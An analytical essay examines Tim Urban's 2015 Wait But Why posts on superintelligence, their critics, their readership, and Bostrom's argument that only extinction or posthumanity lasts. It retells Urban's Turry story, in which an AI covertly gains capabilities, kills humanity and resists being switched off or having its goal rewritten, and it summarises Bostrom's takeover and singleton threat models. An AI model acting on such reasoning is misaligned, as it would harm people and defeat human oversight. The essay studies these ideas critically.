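# Tim Urban's balance beam: the claim that superintelligence brings immortality or extinction

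## What the 2015 post says

*The AI Revolution* (2015) is a two-part essay about the future of artificial intelligence that the American blogger Tim Urban posted on his website, Wait But Why. In the second part, Urban claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, will probably leave humanity either extinct or permanently safe from extinction. He credits this idea to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and illustrates it by picturing every species walking along a balance beam until something knocks it off one side or the other.

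Urban started Wait But Why with Andrew Finn in 2013, according to Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor that hosted him on its podcast. He writes and draws the site himself. A typical post explains a large subject, such as the apparent absence of aliens or Elon Musk's companies, at great length, with jokes and stick figures. Urban came to AI as an outsider. He explains in the opening note to Part 1 on Wait But Why (2015) that the post took three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading, and that he split it in two because it grew so long.

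Part 1, "The Road to Superintelligence", came out on January 22, 2015. In it, Urban sorts AI into three grades. Narrow AI does one task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is at least as capable as a human in every area. Superintelligence, or ASI, is more capable still.

Urban's case that the upper grades may be close starts from the idea that progress speeds up. He imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and supposes that the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, the man from 1750 would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, before farming, and the hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years further. The intervals get shorter toward the present, a pattern that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence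 Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, went through both parts of the post line by line in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He agreed with Urban in general but called the claim of accelerating returns heavily debated, because it may hold for information technology and fail for energy or transport. He added that most of Urban's essay does not depend on it.

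In *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), the blogger Jason Kottke picked out Urban's key passage, which describes what could happen after AGI. An AI with the goal of improving its own intelligence makes itself smarter, which makes the next improvement easier and larger, and the gains compound into an "intelligence explosion". In Urban's example, a machine with a four-year-old's understanding of the world could unify general relativity and quantum mechanics within an hour and, ninety minutes later, be 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

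Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. Following Bostrom, Urban calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He reports that Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff is most likely. Muehlhauser pointed out that this was a minority position among experts. He also pointed out that a machine can't learn everything by computing faster, because some learning requires waiting for a slow natural process.

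### The balance beam

Part 2 on Wait But Why, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed on January 27, 2015. Urban begins it by distinguishing speed of thought from quality of thought. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still never build a skyscraper, or understand that somebody had built the ones it sees. A machine only slightly above humans in quality of thought would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the chimp, and Urban expects an intelligence explosion to go much further. He compares the arrival of such a machine to hitting a tripwire. Evolution gradually produces more intelligence until some species can build superintelligence, and then everything changes for all living things at once.

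Urban next compares a species' existence to walking along a balance beam, where falling off means extinction. He says 99.9% of species have already fallen off, and he thinks a rival species, a change in nature or an asteroid will eventually knock off any that remain. He therefore describes extinction as an attractor state, a term he attributes to Bostrom for a condition that a system tends to fall into and then stay in.

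Urban then credits Bostrom with the view that there is a second attractor state, species immortality, on the other side of the beam. A species that reaches it can never go extinct. On this view, nothing on Earth has done so because nothing has yet been intelligent enough to work out how. Urban concludes that superintelligence would make immortality reachable for the first time, and would have such a great impact that it is likely to knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other.

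Those are separate claims, and the second is much stronger. A technology could make permanent safety possible and still leave people walking along the beam for a very long time. The beam passage offers little argument against this possibility beyond the size of the change. It also has no source note, although Urban annotates much of the rest of the post, so readers have to look elsewhere for Bostrom's own argument for two lasting outcomes.

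"Immortality" also has two meanings in the post, because Urban writes of bringing both individual humans and the species to the second attractor state. A species could be safe from extinction while each of its members still died at eighty, and people who had stopped ageing could all die in one catastrophe. Urban does not distinguish between the two meanings in most of what follows.

### Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue

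Urban asks when humanity will hit the tripwire and which side of the beam it will land on. He settles on 2060 as a reasonable middle estimate for the date, adding his own guess about the length of takeoff to the results of an expert survey. He also presents the views of people who think the date is much further off, and of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive.

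Urban charts opinion on which side of the beam humanity will land on. He writes that more than three quarters of the experts he came across belong to one of two groups, which he calls Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. His tally comes from his own reading, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers as a whole divided in 2015.

Urban presents Confident Corner mainly through Kurzweil's views. Kurzweil expects AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, when revolutions in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI will together have transformed the world. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair or replace worn cells. Urban explains that this might overcome ageing because a body wears out like a car, and a car would run forever if somebody kept replacing its parts. Kurzweil goes further and expects machines to replace organs, then blood cells, then parts of the brain, until humans are entirely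 artificial. He also uses this merger to answer the worry about who would control a superintelligence, saying that "it will reflect our values because it will be us."

Urban had expected Kurzweil's critics to call all this impossible. Instead, he kept finding people, including Bostrom, who thought it possible if humanity could first reach superintelligence safely. This is a large part of why Urban takes the good side of the beam seriously, but his sample was narrow. Muehlhauser, who shares the hope, remarked that Bostrom and Kurzweil are both futurists and that most AI scientists would probably say such things obviously can't happen.

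Urban places Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on Anxious Avenue. He explains that people in this group sit near the middle of the chart because they find both extremes plausible and don't know which one is coming, not because they expect a neutral result. Muehlhauser thought the chart made them look too optimistic. He wrote that many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, though others were more hopeful.

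Their concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Urban explains it with an urn he takes from Bostrom. Each invention is a marble drawn from the urn. Most are white and do no great harm, some are red and do serious damage, and a very few may be black and end the species. Humanity has not drawn a black one yet, and Bostrom considers superintelligence the strongest candidate so far. Urban mentions once, before returning to extinction, that existential risk technically includes all humans living in permanent suffering. That future would last, but it would be neither extinction nor what he means by the good side of the beam.

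### The handwriting machine

To show what worries these people, Urban tells a story about Robotica, a fifteen-person start-up that builds Turry, a machine with an arm that practises writing one advertising note by hand. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and to keep getting more accurate. It improves, and then it gets better at improving. One day it asks for samples of casual English, and the staff connect it to the internet for an hour, breaking a rule shared by all AI companies in the story. A month later, gas from tiny self-copying robots kills every human on Earth within a day. Turry then turns the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself, and sends out probes to do the same elsewhere.

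The story is about harm without malice. Urban insists that nobody serious is warning about machines that turn evil as they do in films. Turry's goal never changes, only the means of pursuing it, and Urban draws here on Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Before takeoff, the goal led to nothing worse than faster scanning of handwriting samples. Afterward, humans are an obstacle because they could stop Turry from writing notes by switching it off or rewriting its goal, and they are also made of useful atoms. Urban compares Turry's attitude to that of a person getting a haircut, who bears the hair no ill will.

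Muehlhauser welcomed Urban's point about malice but corrected his account of motives. Urban writes that an AI's motivation is whatever its programmers made it. Muehlhauser replied that most AI systems in 2015 had no overall goal. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, seemed to work from a long list of rules about how to respond. He expected goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous, since nobody can write a rule for every situation.

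Urban tries out a few better goals to show how hard they are to write. A superintelligence told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. One given a fixed moral code might hold humanity to present-day morality forever, and in a thousand years that could feel the way medieval rules would feel now. The best proposal he found was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Urban admits that he would not be happy for humanity's fate to depend on a computer's interpretation of those wishes.

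Urban gives a fuller reason why the result should be permanent only after the Turry story. If takeoff is fast, the first superintelligence might be only days ahead of the second and still far enough ahead to suppress every rival for good. It would then be a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A friendly singleton could watch for dangerous AI and stop it, but one like Turry would face no opposition. Urban fears a singleton like Turry because developers are racing each other and there is more money in building AI than in making it safe. His argument for permanence therefore depends a good deal on a fast takeoff, which he treats elsewhere as an open question.

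### The books behind the post

Urban ends with a long reading list headed by three books, and his notes show roughly what he took from each. He calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the most rigorous look at the dangers, and it was the source of most of the ideas behind the Turry story: the skills a machine gains at takeoff, the "covert preparation" in which it hides them, and the final "strike". The electrodes and a comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb also come from the book.

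Urban considers James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* the best overview of the whole topic. It gave him a second poll of researchers and an explanation for public indifference, that people hear a warning about AI as they would an official warning about vampires. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gave him the idea of humans merging with machines and much of the rest of the optimistic case. Urban notes that the book spends about twenty of its more than 700 pages on dangers.

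### Urban's hedges and his ending

The title offers two outcomes, but the text is more careful. Before he brings in the beam, Urban says that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do or what it will mean for people, and that anyone who pretends otherwise has not understood the idea. His two conclusions about the beam depend on Bostrom and others being right, and from his reading "it seems like they really might be". He writes that superintelligence is "likely" to knock humanity off the beam. When he asks who or what will control that power, and with what motives, he allows that the result could be wonderful, terrible or "something in between".

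These qualifications are easy to overlook. *Quote of the Day* (2026), a post on Joe Huffman's blog, recommends Urban's essay and presents its message as a choice between an AI that solves all our problems and one that kills all biological life, with "no middle ground". Urban bears some of the responsibility, because the vivid parts of his post are also the confident ones. He says nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, but then calls any human attempt to contain one laughable and writes that almost any AI will turn out unfriendly unless its makers plan from the start to make it friendly.

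Urban is least sure of himself at the end of the post. When he thinks about the species, he wants as much caution as possible, however long the delay, because humanity probably gets one attempt, first versions of products tend to be full of bugs, and a million years or more of future lives depend on the result. He repeats Bostrom's consolation that humans get to make the first move.

Then he thinks about not dying, and his argument weakens. He suggests that human music and art may not be that good, and that the people of the future are not really hoping for anything, since they don't exist. He writes that it would be a shame if somebody cured death just after he died. The two meanings of immortality conflict here, because a delay that improved the odds for the species could deprive Urban of his own chance of living forever. He says he has been flip-flopping like this for a month, and he does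 not reach a conclusion. Whichever way readers lean, he asks them to give the subject more thought, talk and effort, because he thinks people are squabbling over problems on the beam when there is a good chance that they are about to leave it.

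## Who read the post, and what it taught them

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people read *The AI Revolution*. Part 1 had 22,000 social media shares by the day Part 2 came out, and someone who recommended the series that day guessed that this meant hundreds of thousands of views. Three years later, in January 2018, Y Combinator told its podcast audience that people had read Urban's posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no aliens) millions of times, but didn't break the number down by subject.

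Other figures are for the whole site. An undated profile by the Next Big Idea Club, a book subscription service, gives Wait But Why over 1.5 million unique visitors in an average month and more than 300,000 email subscribers. *Tim, The Article* (Sinow, 2022), a profile of Urban for the newsletter Tedium, puts the readership at half a million people a month. Many of those readers came for posts on other subjects, such as procrastination or North Korea, so these totals don't show how many people read the AI post. The most useful estimate may be one from Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, though he gave no number. In May 2015 he thought Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since Kurzweil's book about a decade earlier. Part of his job was to know what newcomers were reading.

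The post spread even though it was very long. A user of Product Hunt, a site where people share new products, counted 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading, and made a shortened version because the original had completely changed their view of the future. Kottke shared the series with his readers in February 2015, and Gizmodo's Australian site reprinted the text of Part 1. According to the Next Big Idea Club, Quartz, *The Washington Post*, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Business Insider also regularly republish Urban's work, though this refers to his articles in general. In June 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed the series on its website. In the notice, Guan (2015, *Wait But Why*) called it a "perfect primer for the layperson".

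Musk did more for Urban's career than any other reader. According to Sinow, Musk got in touch after reading the AI posts, and Urban, who already regarded him as a hero, then wrote a long, admiring series about him and his companies. The instalment on Neuralink, Musk's company for connecting brains to computers, is almost 40,000 words long. Urban told Y Combinator that he had met all of Neuralink's founders for it, whereas for the AI post he read three books and about 200 articles and "didn't talk to a soul". Part 2 of the AI post quotes Musk on the danger of "summoning the demon", so he was already worried about AI before he read it.

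### What readers did about it

Sinow had what she calls an unforgettable anxiety attack after spending two hours with the post, and she still rereads it about every six months. One early commenter had thought superintelligence unlikely and now thought it quite likely, but found even the happy version an awful way to organise society. A reader who shared Wait But Why's essay on the blog Mike Industries in 2016 described the likeliest outcomes as "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality", which repeats the title without Urban's hedges. Some readers disagreed with the post. In Boing Boing's *"The Road to Superintelligence," meaty long-read on future of artificial intelligence*, a forum thread about the post, one person expected such machines to have either no desires, like a laptop, or desires that humans couldn't understand.

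It is harder to find out whether the post changed anyone's plans. Urban told Y Combinator that after a talk at MIT, two students told him they were going to work at SpaceX and in AI, respectively, because of his posts. He estimated that this redirected perhaps 120 years of human effort to important things, by people probably more capable than he was. The story is second-hand and involves only two people, and the one who chose SpaceX had presumably been reading Urban's posts about Musk.

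The best systematic evidence comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which surveyed about 200 people in late 2020. Most of them worked on, or were interested in, improving the long-run future, which for many people in that circle includes making AI safe. Open Philanthropy asked how they had first come across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or related ideas such as existential risk. Respondents credited Wait But Why half as often as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The researcher who sorted the answers thought this was surprisingly good for a blog.

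Some respondents were crediting Urban's post on choosing a career, which links to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, rather than his AI post. The timing also favoured anything published around 2015, since that was the median year in which respondents first met these ideas, typically at about the age of 20. Open Philanthropy had chosen the respondents because it expected them to do a lot of good, so the survey could include readers who stayed involved and acted on the ideas, but not the far larger number who were briefly alarmed and then carried on as before.

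First contact is also different from influence. Open Philanthropy asked the same people for the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. The 867 answers included conversations, medical school and an altruistic temperament, and somewhat under half clearly had to do with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. A blog post that somebody read at 20 might have led to these other influences or hardly mattered, and respondents may not know which.

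Surveys of the wider effective altruism movement add little evidence about who read the post. In *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1% of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism from a book, article or blog post, and 22.6% from a personal contact, but the first category includes everything from philosophy books to newspaper columns. In 2019, five of the 92 people who described how they first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours mentioned Wait But Why.

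Self-reports are enough to show that the post introduced some people to the problems they later worked on, but not that those people would have stayed away without it. By early 2015 *Superintelligence* had been published and Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were all voicing worries about AI, so a curious student had plenty of other chances to come across the subject.

### Muehlhauser's corrections

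Urban doesn't claim to be an expert. In the 2018 podcast he put a typical PhD at seven or eight on a ten-point scale of knowledge and said he aims for about six, then tries to make learning the same material more fun for readers. Muehlhauser thought Urban had broadly succeeded. Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, commented under Muehlhauser's reply that the post "got much closer than almost anything I've seen targeting the same audience". Some of Muehlhauser's corrections are trivial, as he admitted. For example, Urban calls the human brain the most complex object in the known universe, and Muehlhauser answers that an African elephant's has three times as many neurons. A few other corrections change what a reader ought to believe.

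Urban took his forecast dates from a 2013 survey in which Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked when there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and Urban presented them as the view of AI experts. Muehlhauser pointed out that these figures pool several groups, some made up mostly of people who were not AI scientists. Among the most-cited living AI scientists, the median for a 50% chance was 2050. He granted that the difference was small.

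The 2060 date for superintelligence is less reliable, because it is Urban's own estimate. The survey asked how likely superintelligence was within two years of AGI and within 30 years, and the median answers were 10% and 75%. Urban guessed that a 50% chance would fall at around 20 years and added 20 to 2040. He says so when he does the sum, but later in Wait But Why he writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", although the survey didn't ask for that date. If he had started from the top scientists' 2050, he would have got 2070.

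Urban backs up the survey with a poll that James Barrat ran at an AGI conference, where 42% of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and only 2% said it would never arrive. Urban finds this striking, but it is less so because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on AGI.

Muehlhauser's complaint that fast takeoff was a minority view rests on figures in Urban's own post, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of two years or less. Bostrom's "fast" takeoff is much quicker than that. Urban dramatises Bostrom's version with Turry, and it is the part people remember, so a reader could easily finish the post thinking that most experts expected something similar.

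Urban writes that Kurzweil's predictions have "a pretty good record" of coming true and links to an article that puts the success rate at 86%. Muehlhauser traced the number to a self-assessment that Kurzweil published in 2010. Independent graders had given him a much lower score. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive, and he gave Kurzweil credit for making so many specific forecasts over decades. No other futurist had done that, so there is nobody to compare him with.

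His correction about pessimism on Anxious Avenue is less well supported. He gave no source for his range of 65% to 85%, and he mentioned another researcher who put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65%. But if he was right about even part of the group, Urban understated the pessimism of the people he relied on, presenting them as torn between two possibilities when many had more or less made up their minds.

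Urban imagines developers giving an early system a crude goal and planning to fix it later. Muehlhauser doubted that a better goal would be enough, because most early AGI designs might be impossible to make safe whatever goal they had. He called this perhaps his most important clarification. He compared the problem to asking a security expert to make Microsoft Windows unhackable within three years. The expert would have to start again from a system built for security, and would succeed only if others had already spent decades working on one. In 2017 Muehlhauser added a note calling his view contentious and saying he gave substantial weight to the views of people who were more optimistic.

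Little of Muehlhauser's criticism reached later readers. A sentence about "cognitive biases" that he mocked has been changed or removed, but the survey passage and the line about programmed motivation remain in the post. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, covered a later talk in which Urban again gave 2040 and 2060 as the median expert predictions.

Even a correction that Urban did print had little effect on at least one devoted reader. His post describes "gray goo", an accident in which self-copying nanobots eat all life on Earth. He later added an email from Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term, dismissing it as a scare story that "belongs with the zombies". Sinow, who has reread the post for years, still says she contemplates gray goo each time.

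### The forecasts in 2026

Urban's dates for AGI (2040) and superintelligence (20 years later) have not arrived, but if anything they now look cautious. In the Wharton talk, his examples of what was still hard for AI included telling a cat from a small dog with pointed ears. In the newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists some of the advances since then. An AI system passed the bar exam in March 2023. Systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and in 2025 AI began to co-author new mathematical proofs.

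*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of authors from a leading machine-learning conference when AI would exceed human performance. Their median date was 2061. Urban's question was different, but his answer was almost the same, so he was hardly an alarmist about timing.

Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 is still open. Urban mentions in a footnote that the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has bet Kurzweil $20,000 that it won't happen by then, and Kapor's bet looked much safer in 2015 than it does now. Kurzweil's forecast for nanotechnology has done worse. According to Urban, Kurzweil expected humans to master building things atom by atom by the 2020s, and nobody is close. Muehlhauser suspected at the time that almost no nanotechnologists agreed, and he could not find the forecast on the page Urban cited.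 Muehlhauser also forecast, cautiously, that machine translation would take at least another ten years to match a mid-level human translator, but language models arguably did so sooner.

Urban's idea of who would build AGI has held up poorly. He wrote that many AI techniques need little capital, so development could go on "in the nooks and crannies of society, unmonitored", and his example was the small start-up behind Turry. The strongest models now come from companies that train them in data centres costing billions of dollars. Small groups can adapt a model that somebody else has trained, but they can't produce one at the frontier themselves. Muehlhauser had accepted Urban's point in part, since AI projects are harder to watch than uranium plants, but he thought somebody could track the 500 most promising researchers and notice if any went quiet. His example was Ilya Sutskever, who helped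 found OpenAI that December. Data centres have turned out to be easier to spot than researchers. Outsiders can see the buildings and power lines, but usually not what a company is training inside, so Urban's worry about secrecy has held up better than his assumption about cost.

When Urban and Muehlhauser disagreed about motives, neither expected systems like today's leading models, which fit neither Urban's programmed goals nor Muehlhauser's lists of rules. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they want, and nobody writes the resulting motives down in the code. Turry's makers knew what her goal was, but the makers of a modern system could choose a sensible goal and still not know whether training had produced it.

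### Urban's later views

In 2018 Urban still saw two possible outcomes. He asked Y Combinator's listeners to imagine human history as a 500-page book in which each page covers two centuries. Industry, flight and the internet arrive on the last page, and page 501 will be either "the coolest story for humans" or the end. He also compared technology to a god running toward us, who will turn out good or bad depending on what people do now. The post had ended by asking people to talk, but in 2018 he also suggested making AI safety researchers into celebrities, with Nobel Prizes and magazine covers. He reasoned that people chase whatever their culture admires, so the smartest students would then want to join them.

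Urban's tone had changed by the time Sinow interviewed him in April 2022. He expected unforeseen consequences, some of them scary, but his gut feeling was that "in 2060, we will be happier". He looked forward to sensors in his body and an AI that would know his genome and blood sugar, tell him what to eat and when to exercise, and catch every cancer early. He was talking about daily life, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and wasn't retracting anything in the post. But 2060 is the year he had given for superintelligence, and the people he now imagined living then were neither extinct nor immortal.

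## The argument that only two outcomes last

Urban writes that every species eventually falls off the beam, but he gives little argument that there are only two places to land. Bostrom had published one six years earlier. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom argued that collapse and plateau become less likely the further ahead one looks, so in the very long run humanity is probably either extinct or posthuman.

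Bostrom argues that the distant future can be easier to predict than the next hundred years. Nobody may know where a traveller will be an hour after she leaves, but it can still be a safe bet that she will have arrived after five. He thinks humanity is also on its way somewhere, because he assumes that people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research never effectively stops. He calls this assumption the Technological Completion Conjecture. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way somebody pours decides where the first piles form, but if they keep pouring, the sand fills the box. He accepts that the conjecture might be false, for example because some technology is physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people try.

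### The four futures

Bostrom mainly uses "extinction" to mean that humans die out and nothing replaces them. Homo sapiens would also disappear if people gradually turned into something else, but he doesn't count that as a disaster if the new beings carry on what humans valued.

Recurrent collapse would mean that civilisation falls apart and rebuilds itself for ever. Past collapses, such as Rome's, were local. A permanent global cycle would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, even one with a realistic chance to prepare, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom doubts that any real danger would stay within such narrow limits.

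In a plateau scenario, technology stops advancing for good before it has radically changed human life. Bostrom thinks it implausible that this has just happened, at a time of exceptionally fast change, so he looks for something that could stop technology a little further on, and finds no law of physics that would. If people could break the problem into manageable steps, difficulty would only delay them, and a permanent barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. People could also decide to stop, but every country and every underground group would have to keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years.

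Bostrom uses "posthuman condition" to mean a level of technology or development that has radically changed human life. A vastly larger population, much longer lives, or technological control over what people see and feel could each be enough. He avoids the word "progress" because more powerful technology might make life worse.

This breadth makes the argument easier to defend. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system that could permanently halt technological change might alter life so much that the result counted as posthuman. Later in the paper, he gives a similar system as a reason a plateau might last. If a permanent police state counts as posthuman, then almost anything that lasts is posthuman or extinct by definition, and the conclusion is much less informative about what to expect.

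### Why the middle empties

Bostrom gives no figures for his long-run argument, but invented ones show how it works. Imagine a large number of civilisations at roughly humanity's level. Each has a 1% chance per century of going extinct and a 2% chance of reaching a posthuman condition. The share that is neither extinct nor posthuman falls to 97% after one century, about 94% after two, 74% after 10 and 5% after 100. Since becoming posthuman is always twice as likely as going extinct, one third of the civilisations eventually go extinct and two thirds become posthuman.

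The argument gives no reason to expect either outcome soon, because smaller chances in the same ratio lead to the same split over a longer time. At 0.01% and 0.02% a century, 97% of the civilisations would have reached neither outcome after 10,000 years, and that share would take about a million years to fall to 5%.

Bostrom allows one exception, in which the chance of leaving the middle shrinks towards zero so fast that a civilisation may never leave. Suppose the combined chance in century *n* is 3% divided by *n* squared, which gives 3% in the first century, 0.75% in the second and 0.33% in the third. Over all future centuries these chances add up to less than 5%, so about 95% of civilisations stay in the middle for ever. If the chance falls more slowly, as 3% divided by *n*, the total grows without limit and every civilisation eventually leaves, though most take an extraordinarily long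 time.

| Combined chance of leaving in century *n* | Still in between after 100 centuries | After a million centuries | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | practically none | none |
| 3% ÷ *n* | 86% | 65% | none |
| 3% ÷ *n*² | 95% | 95% | 95% |

For the exception to hold, a civilisation would have to keep getting better at avoiding disaster and become steadily less likely to transform itself. People learn from danger, so the first condition is plausible. The second is harder to meet if the Technological Completion Conjecture is true, because people who continue research will keep finding ways to transform their lives. They might still decline to use them, and Bostrom points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

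Extinction is permanent, but Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might slip back to a human condition. Posthumanity therefore lasts only if the yearly risk of slipping back keeps falling fast enough. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, half of all posthuman civilisations would slip back within about 700,000 years. If some of those then went extinct, and none of the chances ever fell, all posthuman civilisations would eventually go extinct.

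Bostrom mentions several reasons one might expect the dangers to fall, though he does not present them as established facts. A superintelligence could foresee threats and plan around them. Colonies on several planets and in several solar systems would be hard to destroy at once. And if people had already developed most of the possible revolutionary technologies, any that were going to cause a catastrophe would have done so. But space colonies would protect people better from an asteroid than from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them.

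### The wise singleton

Bostrom's 2009 paper describes the two lasting outcomes, but chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* has a closer match for Urban's "attractor states". The caption to a graph there reads, in part, "there are two attractors: extinction and astronomical capability". The graph shows how a "wise singleton" might develop. "Wise" means patient and well informed about existential risk, and a singleton has only one decision-maker, so it has no opponents.

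The graph plots the singleton's capability over time. A species with very little capability, perhaps because its population is too small, tends to die out quickly. With slightly more, its survival depends on luck. Above a level that Bostrom calls the sustainability threshold, it will almost certainly keep gaining capability until it can colonise and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe.

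This is good evidence that Urban had a real idea of Bostrom's in mind, but Bostrom's idea has conditions that the beam leaves out. A singleton can't lose a war or cut corners in a race, and a wise one is unlikely to blunder. Rivalry and blunders are two of the main ways a civilisation might get stuck or fall back. Bostrom says that present-day humanity is neither wise in this sense nor a singleton.

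Bostrom also puts the threshold very low. According to *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book, he thinks human intelligence is already sufficient. He suggests that people with stone axes might have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, though they had no realistic chance of forming a singleton. A wise world government with today's technology could first improve education and collective decision-making, and postpone dangerous inventions, including machine intelligence, until it was ready for them. Urban makes the good side of the beam depend on superintelligence, but in Bostrom's book humanity lacks wisdom and unity rather than intelligence.

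"Astronomical capability" doesn't have to include any humans either. A hostile AI with no rivals could send out self-copying probes, check every copy for errors so that its goals never drifted, and spread for as long as the universe allowed. Urban's Turry starts doing this after killing everybody. Bostrom's graph tracks whoever is in charge, so Turry is heading for its upper attractor even though humanity has fallen off the bad side of Urban's beam.

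The argument assumes that intelligence brings power. The reading-group notes quote an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without giving any animal power comparable to ours. This is a reason to doubt that every increase in intelligence brings as much power as ours did, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak.

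The number of attractors also depends on what one measures. Bostrom's graph shows only capability. Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, also considers how much power different value systems have and how far they cooperate. His possible end points include a single dominant value system, extinction, stable coexistence between several systems, and cycles that repeat forever. He presents these as possibilities rather than forecasts. Two civilisations with the same godlike technology could still differ permanently in who holds power and whether they are at peace, and those differences might matter more to the people living in them than the technology.

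### What Urban changed

Khatchadourian (2015) also found two extremes in Bostrom's thinking. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile published ten months after Urban's post, says that Bostrom "favors the far ends of possibility". But the profile also describes a future between them, in which people go on living much as they do now, as in *Star Trek*. Urban says that Bostrom reduces all the potential outcomes to two categories, so Urban's readers don't learn about the other two or why Bostrom thinks they will fade.

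Urban also describes the good outcome as more secure than Bostrom does. He writes on Wait But Why that a species that reaches it will be "impervious to extinction forever". Bostrom says only, in his 2009 paper, that the life expectancy of civilisation could become extremely high.

Urban's biggest change to Bostrom's argument is the timescale. He describes a single event, probably around 2060, that knocks humanity off the beam. Bostrom was writing about thousands of years or far longer, and his graphs include a slow climb to posthumanity as well as a sudden jump. He treated the claim that the jump would be abrupt as separate from the claim that it would happen soon. He also noted that the predicted date kept receding by about a year every year. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected it before 2000, in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected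 it by 2045.

For that to happen within a lifetime, superintelligence has to arrive soon, take off fast enough to leave its rivals behind, and become a singleton that can make the result permanent. Urban gives reasons for all three, but none of them follows from Bostrom's long-run argument. Even if each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be only 34%. This figure illustrates how much Urban adds to Bostrom's argument. It isn't an estimate of whether the beam is right, because there may be other routes to a lasting outcome. Bostrom assumes a little less about speed in his book, since he thinks one project would probably gain a decisive lead even if takeoff lasted months or years.

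Urban offers some evidence that experts expect an extreme result. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom that he reports on Wait But Why, respondents on average gave AGI a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad one, and only a 17% chance of a roughly neutral one. Urban guesses that the neutral share would be even lower for superintelligence. But the good and bad categories include outcomes that are not extreme, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether the outcomes would last. A respondent who expected AGI to make the world richer and somewhat healthier would have answered "good" without expecting either immortality or extinction.

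Urban's last change is to treat the survival of the species and endless life for its members as a single outcome. Bostrom's 2009 paper treats longer lives as one possible part of a posthuman condition. Curing ageing would be an enormous change, but it wouldn't make anybody immortal. In the same paper, Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old for ever would live for about a thousand years on average, because accidents and other causes would still kill them.

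The balance beam is probably Urban's own invention. It doesn't appear in *The Future of Humanity* or in the wise-singleton passage, where Bostrom uses graphs. The closest graph shows the human condition as a narrow band, with extinction below it and posthumanity above. Bostrom may have mentioned the beam aloud, since Urban's sources also include a podcast interview with him and a talk he gave at Google. The beam changes the argument slightly. People fall off a beam suddenly, and can fall off either side equally easily, whereas a civilisation could climb out of Bostrom's band over thousands of years and later drop back into it.

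### The stake for people alive now

Bostrom has since formally analyzed Urban's fear that he might die just before somebody cures death. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people who are already alive should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

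In his simplest model, people today have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which he now puts at about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. A failure would kill everybody at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

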